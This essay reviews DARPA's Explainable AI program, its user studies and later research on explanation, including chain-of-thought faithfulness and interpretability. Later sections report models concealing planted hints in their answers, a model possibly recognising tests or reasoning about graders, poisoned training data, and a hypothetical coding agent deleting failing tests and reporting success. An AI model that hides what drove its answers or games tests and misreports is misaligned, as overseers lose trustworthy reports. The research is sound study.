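The team demonstrated CAMEL on a network that detects pedestrians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network is 90% confident that a picture shows a pedestrian. If removing its internal representation of legs lowers this to 40%, while removing that of trees lowers it only to 88%, the legs mattered far more than the trees. The causal model combines many such results, including how concepts interact, and can then answer what-if questions about new cases. The answers can be long, so the interface presents them as a story that leads the user through the main concepts. The team also applied the method to a program that plays the Atari game Amidar.

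CAMEL and dissection both intervene inside the network, so both produce evidence about causes. CAMEL also provides a causal model that a user can question. Like dissection, it depends on concepts that people have named. If the network relies on the shadow under a pedestrian and nobody has listed shadows as a concept, the causal model will attribute the shadow's effect to something else or leave it unexplained. The experiments also assume that one can remove a concept from a network without disturbing others, which is doubtful when the same units serve several concepts.

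### Berkeley's driving models

Berkeley's driving work produced explanations in words. A driving network takes in camera images and outputs controls such as steering and speed. The team trained additional networks to output reasons for the car's actions, for example that it is slowing down because the light ahead is red. The team used Berkeley Deep Drive, a set of real driving videos, and CARLA, a driving simulator.

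Gunning and Aha distinguish two kinds of explanation. *Reflexive* explanations are based only on the model. *Rational* explanations also use an estimate of what the user already believes. For example, a passenger who can see a red light doesn't need to be told about it, but may want to know about a cyclist hidden behind a van. Like Bayesian teaching, rational explanations depend on a guess about the user's mind.

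A sentence is easier to understand than a heat map, but, like the woodpecker caption, it may describe the scene correctly without explaining what the network did. A network that learns to write reasons from human examples may learn only the reasons people usually give for slowing down. Petsiuk and colleagues, whose university belonged to the Berkeley team, wrote that explanation models trained on human reasons "do not produce high-fidelity explanations". One could check whether a red light made the car slow down by editing the light out of the video. If the car still slows down, the light was not the cause.

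The Berkeley researchers also made the system *advisable*, so that a person could influence its driving with a sentence, such as telling it to watch for pedestrians near a school. This was one of the program's few attempts to let users correct a system's errors. Advice also gives users some evidence that an explanation alone cannot. If the car responds properly to "slow down for the cyclist", the network must connect those words to its driving in some way, though the car's stated reasons could still be false.

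## Did the explanations help the people who used them?

Explanations helped some of the people who tested the program's systems, usually modestly, and DARPA never established which method helps most. Independent experiments have since produced similar results. They also suggest that explanations often make people more willing to follow an AI without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

### What the psychologists wanted to measure

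In the psychology team's model, as Gunning and Aha present it, an explanation affects the user's satisfaction, then their mental model, then their performance on the task and, finally, their trust. An explanation can fail at any of these steps. A user may like it and learn nothing from it, or learn a lot about the system and do the task no better. The psychologists therefore wanted to measure each step separately. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) also distinguishes an explanation's *goodness* from users' *satisfaction* with it. A judge can assess goodness from the explanation alone, before anyone has used it. The team supplied a checklist for this and wanted independent judges, not the system's developers, to fill it in. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with the explanation, and it covers qualities like detail, completeness and usefulness.

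Neither measure reliably detects an unfaithful explanation. Tests of users' mental models are stricter. Evaluators can ask users to predict the system's next action, answer questions about how it works, or say how they would intervene to change its behavior. Gunning and Aha also list artificial decisions, which evaluators add to a task to find out what the user has understood. The team's *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that an explanation should increase trust only where that trust is justified.

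An evaluator therefore has to look separately at the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Take a task with two possible answers. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $p$ the share of its correct recommendations that the user accepts, and $q$ the share of its wrong ones that the user rejects. Then

$$\text{user's accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

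Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and raises acceptance of every recommendation, right or wrong, by $d$. Then $p$ goes up by $d$, $q$ goes down by $d$, and accuracy changes by $(2a-1)\,d$. If the AI is right 90% of the time and acceptance rises by 10 percentage points, the user's accuracy rises by 8 points, but the user catches fewer of the AI's errors. Any persuasive explanation will look helpful on this measure as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

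### How the evaluation changed

The program soon dropped its plan to have the teams work on common problems in Phase 2. Its managers decided they would learn more from many approaches in many domains, so each team kept testing its system on its own problems. The program had three major evaluations, one in Phase 1 and two in Phase 2.

The Naval Research Laboratory's evaluators, led by the cognitive systems engineer Eric Vorm, developed an *explanation scoring system* for the final year. Despite its name, it graded the design of each team's user study. The evaluators assessed whether the task, domain, explanations, interface, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis were appropriate and sound.

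The psychology team also delivered less than DARPA had asked for. At the end of the program, the managers conceded that the computational model of explanation had been "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which were diagrams and verbal accounts of how explaining works. These helped the evaluators decide what to measure, but they still had to try an explanation on people to find out whether it worked.

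The main drawback of the change was that the program could not rank its methods. A score for study design measures how credible a result is, not how large it is, so a team could get full marks for a careful experiment in which its explanations had no effect. Nobody had RISE and Bayesian teaching explain the same model to the same kind of user, so a developer choosing between them can't learn from the program which works better. Without common problems, each team could also pick a task that suited its method.

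In return, DARPA got a wider range of tasks and probably better experiments. Machine learning groups often judged explanations by whether they looked reasonable, and the scoring system made them state a hypothesis and choose suitable users. It would have been hard to find one problem that was fair to both pedestrian detectors and game-playing systems. But a small shared task in each challenge area, alongside the teams' own, would have given a partial ranking.

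### Who took part

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A local ethics board reviewed each study's protocol, and then a Defense Department office reviewed the protocol and the board's findings.

The eleven developer teams averaged more than 1,100 participants each, a large number for research of this kind. But about 85% of the participants were unsupervised, and most of those were presumably not intelligence analysts or vehicle operators, the users DARPA had in mind. An online worker who spends half an hour labeling pictures has little reason to study an explanation closely, while an analyst who has to defend a report to a superior has more reason and knows more about the subject.

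### Oregon State's comparison of four explanations

One of the program's most informative experiments came from Oregon State. It followed the original four-condition plan fairly closely but left out the non-explainable baseline. The researchers asked 124 people to work out how an AI played a tank game. Each participant got no explanation, saliency maps, bars showing the AI's predicted rewards for each option, or both maps and bars.

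In a two-hour session, each participant went through 14 of the AI's decisions. For each one, they predicted what the AI would do, then saw its choice along with any explanation, and commented on it. At the end they wrote down how they thought the AI made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

Dodge and colleagues report that only the participants who saw both maps and bars described the AI significantly better than those who saw no explanation. The reward bars helped participants predict the next move more than the saliency maps did. However, how well participants predicted varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and the researchers found no evidence that any group improved with practice. They concluded that there was no clear winner.

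The two measures of the mental model thus gave different results. Someone who describes well how the AI makes decisions may still fail to predict what it will do next, and DARPA's analyst or operator would care more about the prediction.

The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of this AI because the AI lacked a coherent model of the game. They built a second agent for a game based on *StarCraft II*. It predicted the consequences of possible moves and searched through them, much as a chess program does, so its search tree could serve as a complete explanation of each decision. Eleven students saw explanations with the search tree, and 11 others saw explanations of an agent that did not look ahead. Those with the tree made 48 comments about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the others made 20. This result is only suggestive, because the samples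 were small and a comment that draws on an explanation is not necessarily correct.

### Finding an AI's mistakes

Oregon State's next study found a larger effect, which did not come from the explanations themselves. The team had noticed that participants were struggling to understand the AI while also having to invent a method for doing so. The researchers therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for learning from exercises.

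In their version, the participant first says what should happen next in the game. After watching what the AI does, the participant describes what happened, explains why, and writes down what to learn from it. The prediction comes before the explanation so that the participant has to think about the decision instead of simply going along with the AI.

The team then tested whether experienced players of such games, with no background in AI, could find ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a significantly larger share of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

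The study shows that the same explanation can be much more useful to someone who has a method for using it. It does not show whether explanations are better than none, because both groups had them. The researchers told participants to look for faults, whereas in most experiments on AI advice, participants accept or reject a series of recommendations.

### Berkeley's finding about trust

The Berkeley team reported that letting people advise its driving system increased their trust more than explanations alone did. The program's managers called the result "intriguing" and expected people to prefer systems they could quickly correct.

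The finding is plausible, but it concerns how much people trusted the car, not whether that trust was appropriate. A passenger may trust a car more because it slowed down on request, but the car may still fail to detect the next cyclist. Testing whether advice makes trust more appropriate would require comparing how much people trust the car in situations it handles well and in situations it handles badly.

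### More confidence without better judgment

Several experiments from 2026, outside the DARPA program, made this comparison or a similar one. In one of them, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered each question three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% with the AI's answer, and 48.8% with the explanation. The last difference could easily be chance, but their confidence still increased after they saw the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so someone who copied its answers would have done far better.

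This design is somewhat unfavorable to explanations. By the third stage, participants had already considered the AI's answer and made up their minds, and people don't like to change their answers. An explanation shown with the AI's answer might have had more effect.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI's predictions, so its results don't rely on reported confidence. Explanations written by a language model changed how often participants followed the predictions, but made no significant difference to how often participants were right. The most persuasive explanations seem to have backfired, since participants followed the AI less readily when they saw them.

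*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported an experiment in which explanations had a small benefit. They increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when participants received one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they received a separate one for each type of input. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is not a reliable difference. The benefit must therefore have come mainly from people accepting correct advice more often. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

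Other experiments have had more favorable results. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online participants classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations improved performance.

Doctors may benefit too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, covers 34 studies that measured how explainable AI affected clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. In one study, explanations by example raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that showed SmoothGrad maps alongside its answers, but much of that gain may have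 come from the answers rather than the maps. A count like this treats large and small effects alike and can't correct for unpublished negative results.

### What the combined evidence shows

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. For AI advice, the result depends heavily on whether a person with an AI is compared to the person alone, the AI alone, or the same person getting the AI's recommendations without explanations. A system can look very good on the first comparison and poor on the other two.

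Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made the first two comparisons across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI help did much better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in 2026, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern:

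| Analysis | Evidence | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 results, mostly older kinds of AI | +0.64 | −0.23 | no significant difference |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 1,955 results, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 (171 results) | larger gains over people alone |

Two tasks from the 2024 analysis show how combining people with AI can help or hurt. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI's help reached 69%, so they would have done better to leave the task to the AI. In the other, participants classified pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task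 are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, explaining the AI's verdict on a hotel review can't do much to help a user who doesn't know what a fake review looks like.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations and suggested that researchers might give the subject less attention. Their 2026 result is more encouraging, but it concerns only gains over people working alone, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in ways besides the explanations. They call this part of their analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. If the same was true in the DARPA studies, which relied heavily on crowdworkers, the results may understate what an analyst or operator would gain.

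The third comparison matters most to an agency deciding whether to pay for explanations, because its users would get the AI's recommendations anyway. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) presented an early meta-analysis of explainable decision support, and a fuller one followed in 2026. People did better with explainable AI than with no support, but explanations added little to the AI's advice. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself, so DARPA's lack of a ranking of methods now seems a smaller loss than it would have in 2021.

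Explanations tend to increase trust, but only slightly. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which cannot show whether the AI deserved that trust.

Sargent and colleagues studied transparency, a broader category that covers any information about how an automated system works. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarizes their meta-analysis of 89 experiments as showing that transparency improved speed, error rates and effective reliance, but possibly also led people to rely too much on a system when it was wrong. The persuasive explanation in the calculation above would produce this combination.

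### Were the explanations bad, or the experiments?

Defenders of explainable AI reply that such results reflect the design of the experiments more than the value of explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session, no practice, about 30 trials, and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Under those conditions, users could hardly learn when to believe the AI, however good its explanations were.

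Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate comes from just 24 results and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, and Berger and colleagues say that only an experiment that does so could establish whether feedback caused the difference.

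Their argument seems right for the laboratory, but it applies less easily to DARPA's users. An intelligence analyst may wait months to learn whether a flagged activity mattered, and may never learn what the system failed to flag. An operator who reviews simulated missions gets feedback much sooner, so explanations might help more in training than in daily use.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that explanations have performed poorly in health care research partly because researchers assume that people use AI in one way, by accepting or rejecting an output that directly answers their question. Doctors might instead use an explanation to decide which test to order, and an experiment that scores only the final diagnosis would miss this.

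In a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), participants who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more than those who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation. They presumably had to think about the explanation because they had no answer to copy. Oregon State's review procedure may work for a similar reason, since people must commit to a prediction first.

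Poor explanations are surely part of the problem too. Some popular saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, so they can reveal its mistakes only by luck. One study in the medical imaging review found that trust fell because the explanations highlighted the wrong regions, which is arguably how users should react.

But if researchers blame every negative result on a bad explanation or a bad task, no experiment could count against explainable AI. They would need to decide before each experiment what counts as a good explanation and a fair test. The psychology team's checklist and the Naval Research Laboratory's scoring system could both serve this purpose, although the program did not publish a ranking of methods based on either.

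### What the psychology team recommended later

The psychologists kept publishing after the program ended, and they came to criticize their original model, which treated an explanation as something the system delivers and the user absorbs. By 2023, members of the team called this "spoon feeding." They argued that people mostly explain a system to themselves, so the system should give them material to work with, such as contrasting cases, examples of failure, and a way to change an input and see what happens. They also thought that users need explanations mainly when something surprises them, and that a permanent panel of reasons may just take up screen space.

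Much of this was familiar from research on intelligent tutoring systems, software from the 1970s and 1980s that taught students and tried to model what they understood. William Clancey, who had worked on such systems, was on the psychology team. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists publications including a 2021 paper on the lessons of tutoring systems for explainable AI and several sets of recommendations for testing.

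The team wanted prototypes tested on realistic tasks with representative users, and warned that results from more convenient tests, such as having non-experts classify birds, might not carry over to real work. But it did not want every prototype to go through a long series of large experiments. In *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in Empirically Evaluating Human–AI Work Systems*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argued that some rules of traditional laboratory research are unsuited to testing systems of people and AI, and proposed requirements for avoiding "unnecessary rigor". This advice makes sense for improving a prototype within a four-year program. It is riskier for establishing that explanations improve judgment, because the effects in the larger literature are small enough for a quick test to miss or exaggerate.

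The psychologists also asked professionals what they wanted from explanations. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 people who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, among them former military personnel, government scientists and independent consultants. What they needed from an explanation depended on their roles, and most had held more than one. Some had to explain a system to others, so they needed explanations that would satisfy those people too. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works.

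The team used the interviews to produce a "playbook" that lists what people in different roles want from explanations and what can go wrong. The sample was small, and although four of the 18 people interviewed had experience as end users, that was no longer anyone's main role. Only about half of the 18 said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. Some wanted access to an engineer or a vendor they trusted.

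## Which assumptions of the Explainable AI program held, and what did it leave out?

DARPA's Explainable AI program assumed that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, and that an explanation is good if it helps the person who sees it. The first assumption was too strong. The second made sense for an agency that serves analysts and operators, but it meant that no team had to show that its explanations were true. The program also ended shortly before large language models became the systems that most needed explaining, and its plans did not cover AI that pursues something other than what its users want.

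### Must an accurate model be hard to explain?

In its 2016 call, DARPA described "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a chart of one against the other. Deep learning was at the accurate but opaque end, decision trees were at the other, and about a dozen techniques lay in between. DARPA did not base the chart on measurements, and it labeled the version in its slides for bidders "notional". In 2019, Gunning and Aha softened the claim slightly, writing that there "seems to be" such a tension.

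In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin used this chart as an example of what was wrong with the field and called the trade-off a myth. The chart's axes have no units, and it is hard to imagine a fair experiment that would produce it. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would be weak evidence about interpretable models in general. Rudin argued that when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of past arrests, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

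One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a simple model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates.

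An algorithm found those three rules by searching for the list that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took less than a minute for the Broward County data.

Simple models also help people find and avoid errors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by understanding its models, because that exposed errors in the data that it could fix. Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

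Rudin therefore wanted people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and proposed a rule against deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is.

This is a convincing criticism of the chart, but less so of the program. Interpretable models were one of the three strategies in DARPA's call, and its example of such a model, the Bayesian rule list, came from a paper Rudin co-wrote. DARPA was also mainly interested in images, video and simulated vehicles. Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that researchers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. One of Rudin's examples also supports explaining black boxes. A network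 that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the equipment and is not direct evidence about the patient. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have exposed this, "or even an explainable model".

The program's managers also partly changed their minds. When the program ended in 2021, they reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that a network trained to give explanations along with its answers gets extra guidance about what to learn. For instance, a bird classifier that also has to mention the red spot on a woodpecker's head must learn to detect red spots. They gave no figures in their summary and warned that the benefit might not appear in every case.

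Their finding casts doubt on whether the tradeoff is "inherent", but it supports a weaker claim than Rudin's. The classifier in this example is still a black box with an additional output. It may have learned better features by describing red spots, but it could still base its decision on the tree bark. Interpretability may well reduce accuracy somewhat on a particular problem, and the only way to find out is to build both kinds of model and compare them. That comparison is not yet possible for language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation.

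### Convincing explanations that are false

DARPA judged explanations by their effect on users. A bidder asked whether a good explanation depends on what the user already knows and accepts. DARPA replied in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that an explanation did not have to persuade anyone that it was correct, and only had to give "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". DARPA did not say in its answer that the rationale had to match how the machine actually reached the decision.

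An invented case shows how a false explanation could score well. Suppose a system searches video for trucks loading at warehouses, and explains each alert by outlining the crates. Almost all the loading in its training footage took place in front of one camera, and the system has simply learned to flag whatever that camera records. Evaluators test it on 100 clips from the same site:

| | From that camera (flagged) | From other cameras (not flagged) |
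|---|---|---|
| Loading | 46 clips | 4 clips |
| No loading | 4 clips | 46 clips |

The system is right about 92 clips. An analyst who believes the explanation expects an alert whenever trucks are loading, and is also right about 92 clips. The analyst finds the outlines clear, works faster with them, and trusts a system that is usually right. The explanation therefore does well on satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust. Then the analyst's unit moves the system to a site without that camera. The system flags nothing, and the analyst concludes that no trucks are loading there.

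Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind, in which ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. Rudin argues that every approximation carries some of this risk, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the user cannot tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

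Language models make the problem more pressing because they explain themselves fluently. Many of them write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. To test whether such an account is faithful, researchers usually change one thing in the prompt and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the test in this way. Let $Y$ be the model's original decision, and let $Y'$ and $Z'$ be its decision and explanation after the researchers add a factor $\Delta$ to the prompt. Then

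$$\text{the explanation is faithful} \iff \big(Y' \neq Y \ \text{ exactly when }\ Z' \text{ mentions } \Delta\big)$$

An explanation fails if it leaves out a factor that changed the decision, or if it cites one that made no difference. This definition is a little crude, because a factor can raise a model's confidence without changing its decision.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a test like this to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Young asked them 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the text led a model to switch to the answer it suggested. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. A model's size made little difference, but the type of hint mattered a great deal:

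| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

These percentages are rough. Classifying the same cases a second way gave an overall figure of 82.6%. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in earlier studies, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

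People who read only a model's final answer learn much less than people who also read its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time.

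Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no to the first question, and in the example it correctly compared the hemispheres. It also answered no to the second question 63% of the time, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but no single rule could lead to both answers.

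By a strict definition, this pattern appeared in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, the worst model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the best. The low rates for the better models are reassuring, though all of these models are now old. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also arise because word order affects which facts a model recalls. But they found signs of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models were partly justifying an answer they already leaned toward.

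DARPA could reasonably reply that an operator may not need to know the true cause of a decision if the explanation lets the operator predict the next one, and the program included such predictions among its measures. In the warehouse example, the prediction test failed to expose the false explanation because the crates and the camera nearly always went together in the test clips. If the evaluators had added many clips of loading from other cameras, the analyst's predictions would have gone badly wrong and revealed the error.

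*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to produce such revealing cases for language models. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behavior. An AI agent then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The model had evidently relied on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

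Karvonen and colleagues consider an explanation good if it helps someone predict the results of experiments like this one. DARPA's test of mental models was based on much the same idea. Its weakness was that it did not require anyone to choose cases where a false explanation would lead to different predictions from the true one.

### What carried over to language models

The program's easiest methods to adapt to language models are those that need only a model's inputs and outputs. A researcher can remove words from a prompt, much as RISE hides parts of an image, and see how the response changes. CHIVE uses the same principle, but an agent chooses the edits, so it needs only 5 to 15 experiments, while RISE needs thousands of random masks. A complete CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars.

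The methods for game-playing programs are harder to adapt to language models. Reward decomposition requires someone to divide the reward into named parts before training, which is awkward when the reward comes from people's preferences between whole answers. The state machines worked because a game-playing program has few possible actions and a memory that compresses into a small number of codes. A language model, by contrast, chooses each word from many thousands and can refer back to a long text.

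Of the program's methods, network dissection, which names the parts of a network and switches them off, is the closest to current research. The Raytheon BBN team wanted to turn the names of active neurons into sentences. Gunning and Aha give the example of a system that calls an object a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Tools for language models now produce something similar. One that Karvonen and colleagues tested uses a sparse autoencoder to list the 15 most active features at a given point in the text, with a description of each. A language model can write these descriptions, so researchers no longer need a set of concepts that people labeled in advance.

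The two lines of work also share researchers. David Bau, lead author of the dissection papers, later turned to language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues disrupted a model's internal activity and restored it piece by piece to find where the model stored a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They then edited the model's weights to change the fact. The approach resembles Bau's earlier work on image generators, in which researchers switched off units for trees and the trees disappeared from the images.

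The 2017 dissection experiments suggested that single neurons were the right parts of a network to study, since they matched human concepts far more often than combinations of neurons did. Many researchers later came to believe that neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts, so they turned to sparse autoencoders.

The biggest change has been in whom the explanations are for. DARPA told bidders that its user was an expert in the subject but not in AI. Researchers at AI companies now mostly study a model's internals for the people who build and test it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to investigate whether a model had recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested, and whether it was reasoning about how a grader would score it. An intelligence analyst in 2017 had no reason to ask either question about an image classifier. DARPA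 returned to the study of model internals in 2026 with AI Forge.

### Systems with aims of their own

When DARPA was planning the program in 2015, the press was full of speculation about superintelligence and an AI apocalypse. In 2021, the program's managers wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity".

Five years later, the AI developer Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated that risk "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Although the rating is still low, the managers' remark now looks premature.

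DARPA also treated the machine as an honest but fallible assistant when it designed the program. Its six questions for the machine include when it fails and how to correct its errors, but not whether it is trying to do something else. A system with another aim may have reason to give a misleading explanation, and a user-satisfaction survey would reward it for doing so skillfully. For example, a coding agent that deletes the failing tests can give a clear, brief and true report that all remaining tests now pass, without mentioning the deletion.

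The program came closest to this problem in work on poisoned training data, which someone has altered to make a model misbehave later. One project built a tool for inspecting such data and applied it to a collection from TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence agencies. But in that work, the hostile aim belongs to the person who tampered with the data.

The program's managers don't deserve much of the blame for this. Their job was to help operators and analysts, and their teams were working with pedestrian detectors and Atari-playing systems, which were incapable of scheming against people. DARPA had also told bidders that the general problem of trust between people and machines was outside the program's scope. But requiring teams to test explanations for faithfulness would have been within scope. Such tests would have helped the analyst with the warehouse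 videos, and later researchers could have used them on more capable systems.

Research on model internals has not yet given operators what DARPA wanted for them either. Karvonen and colleagues showed an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, transcripts of another model's behavior and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behavior. In some runs, the agent could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. One was the sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the activity in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two models. The researchers got the same result with agents from OpenAI and Google, and again after another AI spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

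The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they rarely connected the two. In one tool's output, the researchers found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. An operator needs that connection to know why a system did something or when it will do it again.

The agent in this experiment could read the model's activity but not interfere with it, so the result does not apply to methods that switch off parts of a network. Similar tools have still helped researchers find hidden behavior that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behavior is easier to find because it leaves traces unrelated to the prompt. The tools may therefore be better at revealing a hidden aim than at explaining an ordinary mistake, although behavior planted for a test may be easier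 to find than behavior that arose by itself.

Training on the results of past experiments worked better. Models trained on CHIVE's records became much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior, including for kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. But a second model trained on the same records predicted the first model's behavior just as well. DARPA wanted systems that could explain themselves to their users, and in this experiment the system had no advantage over an outside observer with the same evidence.

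## How did In the Moment measure a person's values and make an AI follow them?

In the Moment (ITM) tried to build AI that makes the choices its user would make, whereas DARPA's earlier Explainable AI program had tried to earn users' trust by explaining the AI's decisions. ITM researchers described a person's values as scores on a few attributes, such as how strongly a medic favors patients from their own unit, and then had an AI choose whatever best fit those scores. This worked fairly well on questions written to test one attribute at a time, but it is much less certain that a few scores can capture how a real medic decides.

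### Decisions without a right answer

DARPA announced In the Moment in March 2022 under program manager Matt Turek, who had run the second half of Explainable AI. The program began with medical triage, in which a medic with too many casualties and too few supplies decides whom to treat first. Experts often disagree about such choices. This is a problem for machine learning because developers usually train and grade a model on examples with agreed answers.

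In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Turek said that because the rules of the road don't change, developers can build fixed values for risk into the simulator that trains a self-driving car. Turek thought this wouldn't work for triage in combat, where the situation changes quickly and commanders want different things on different missions.

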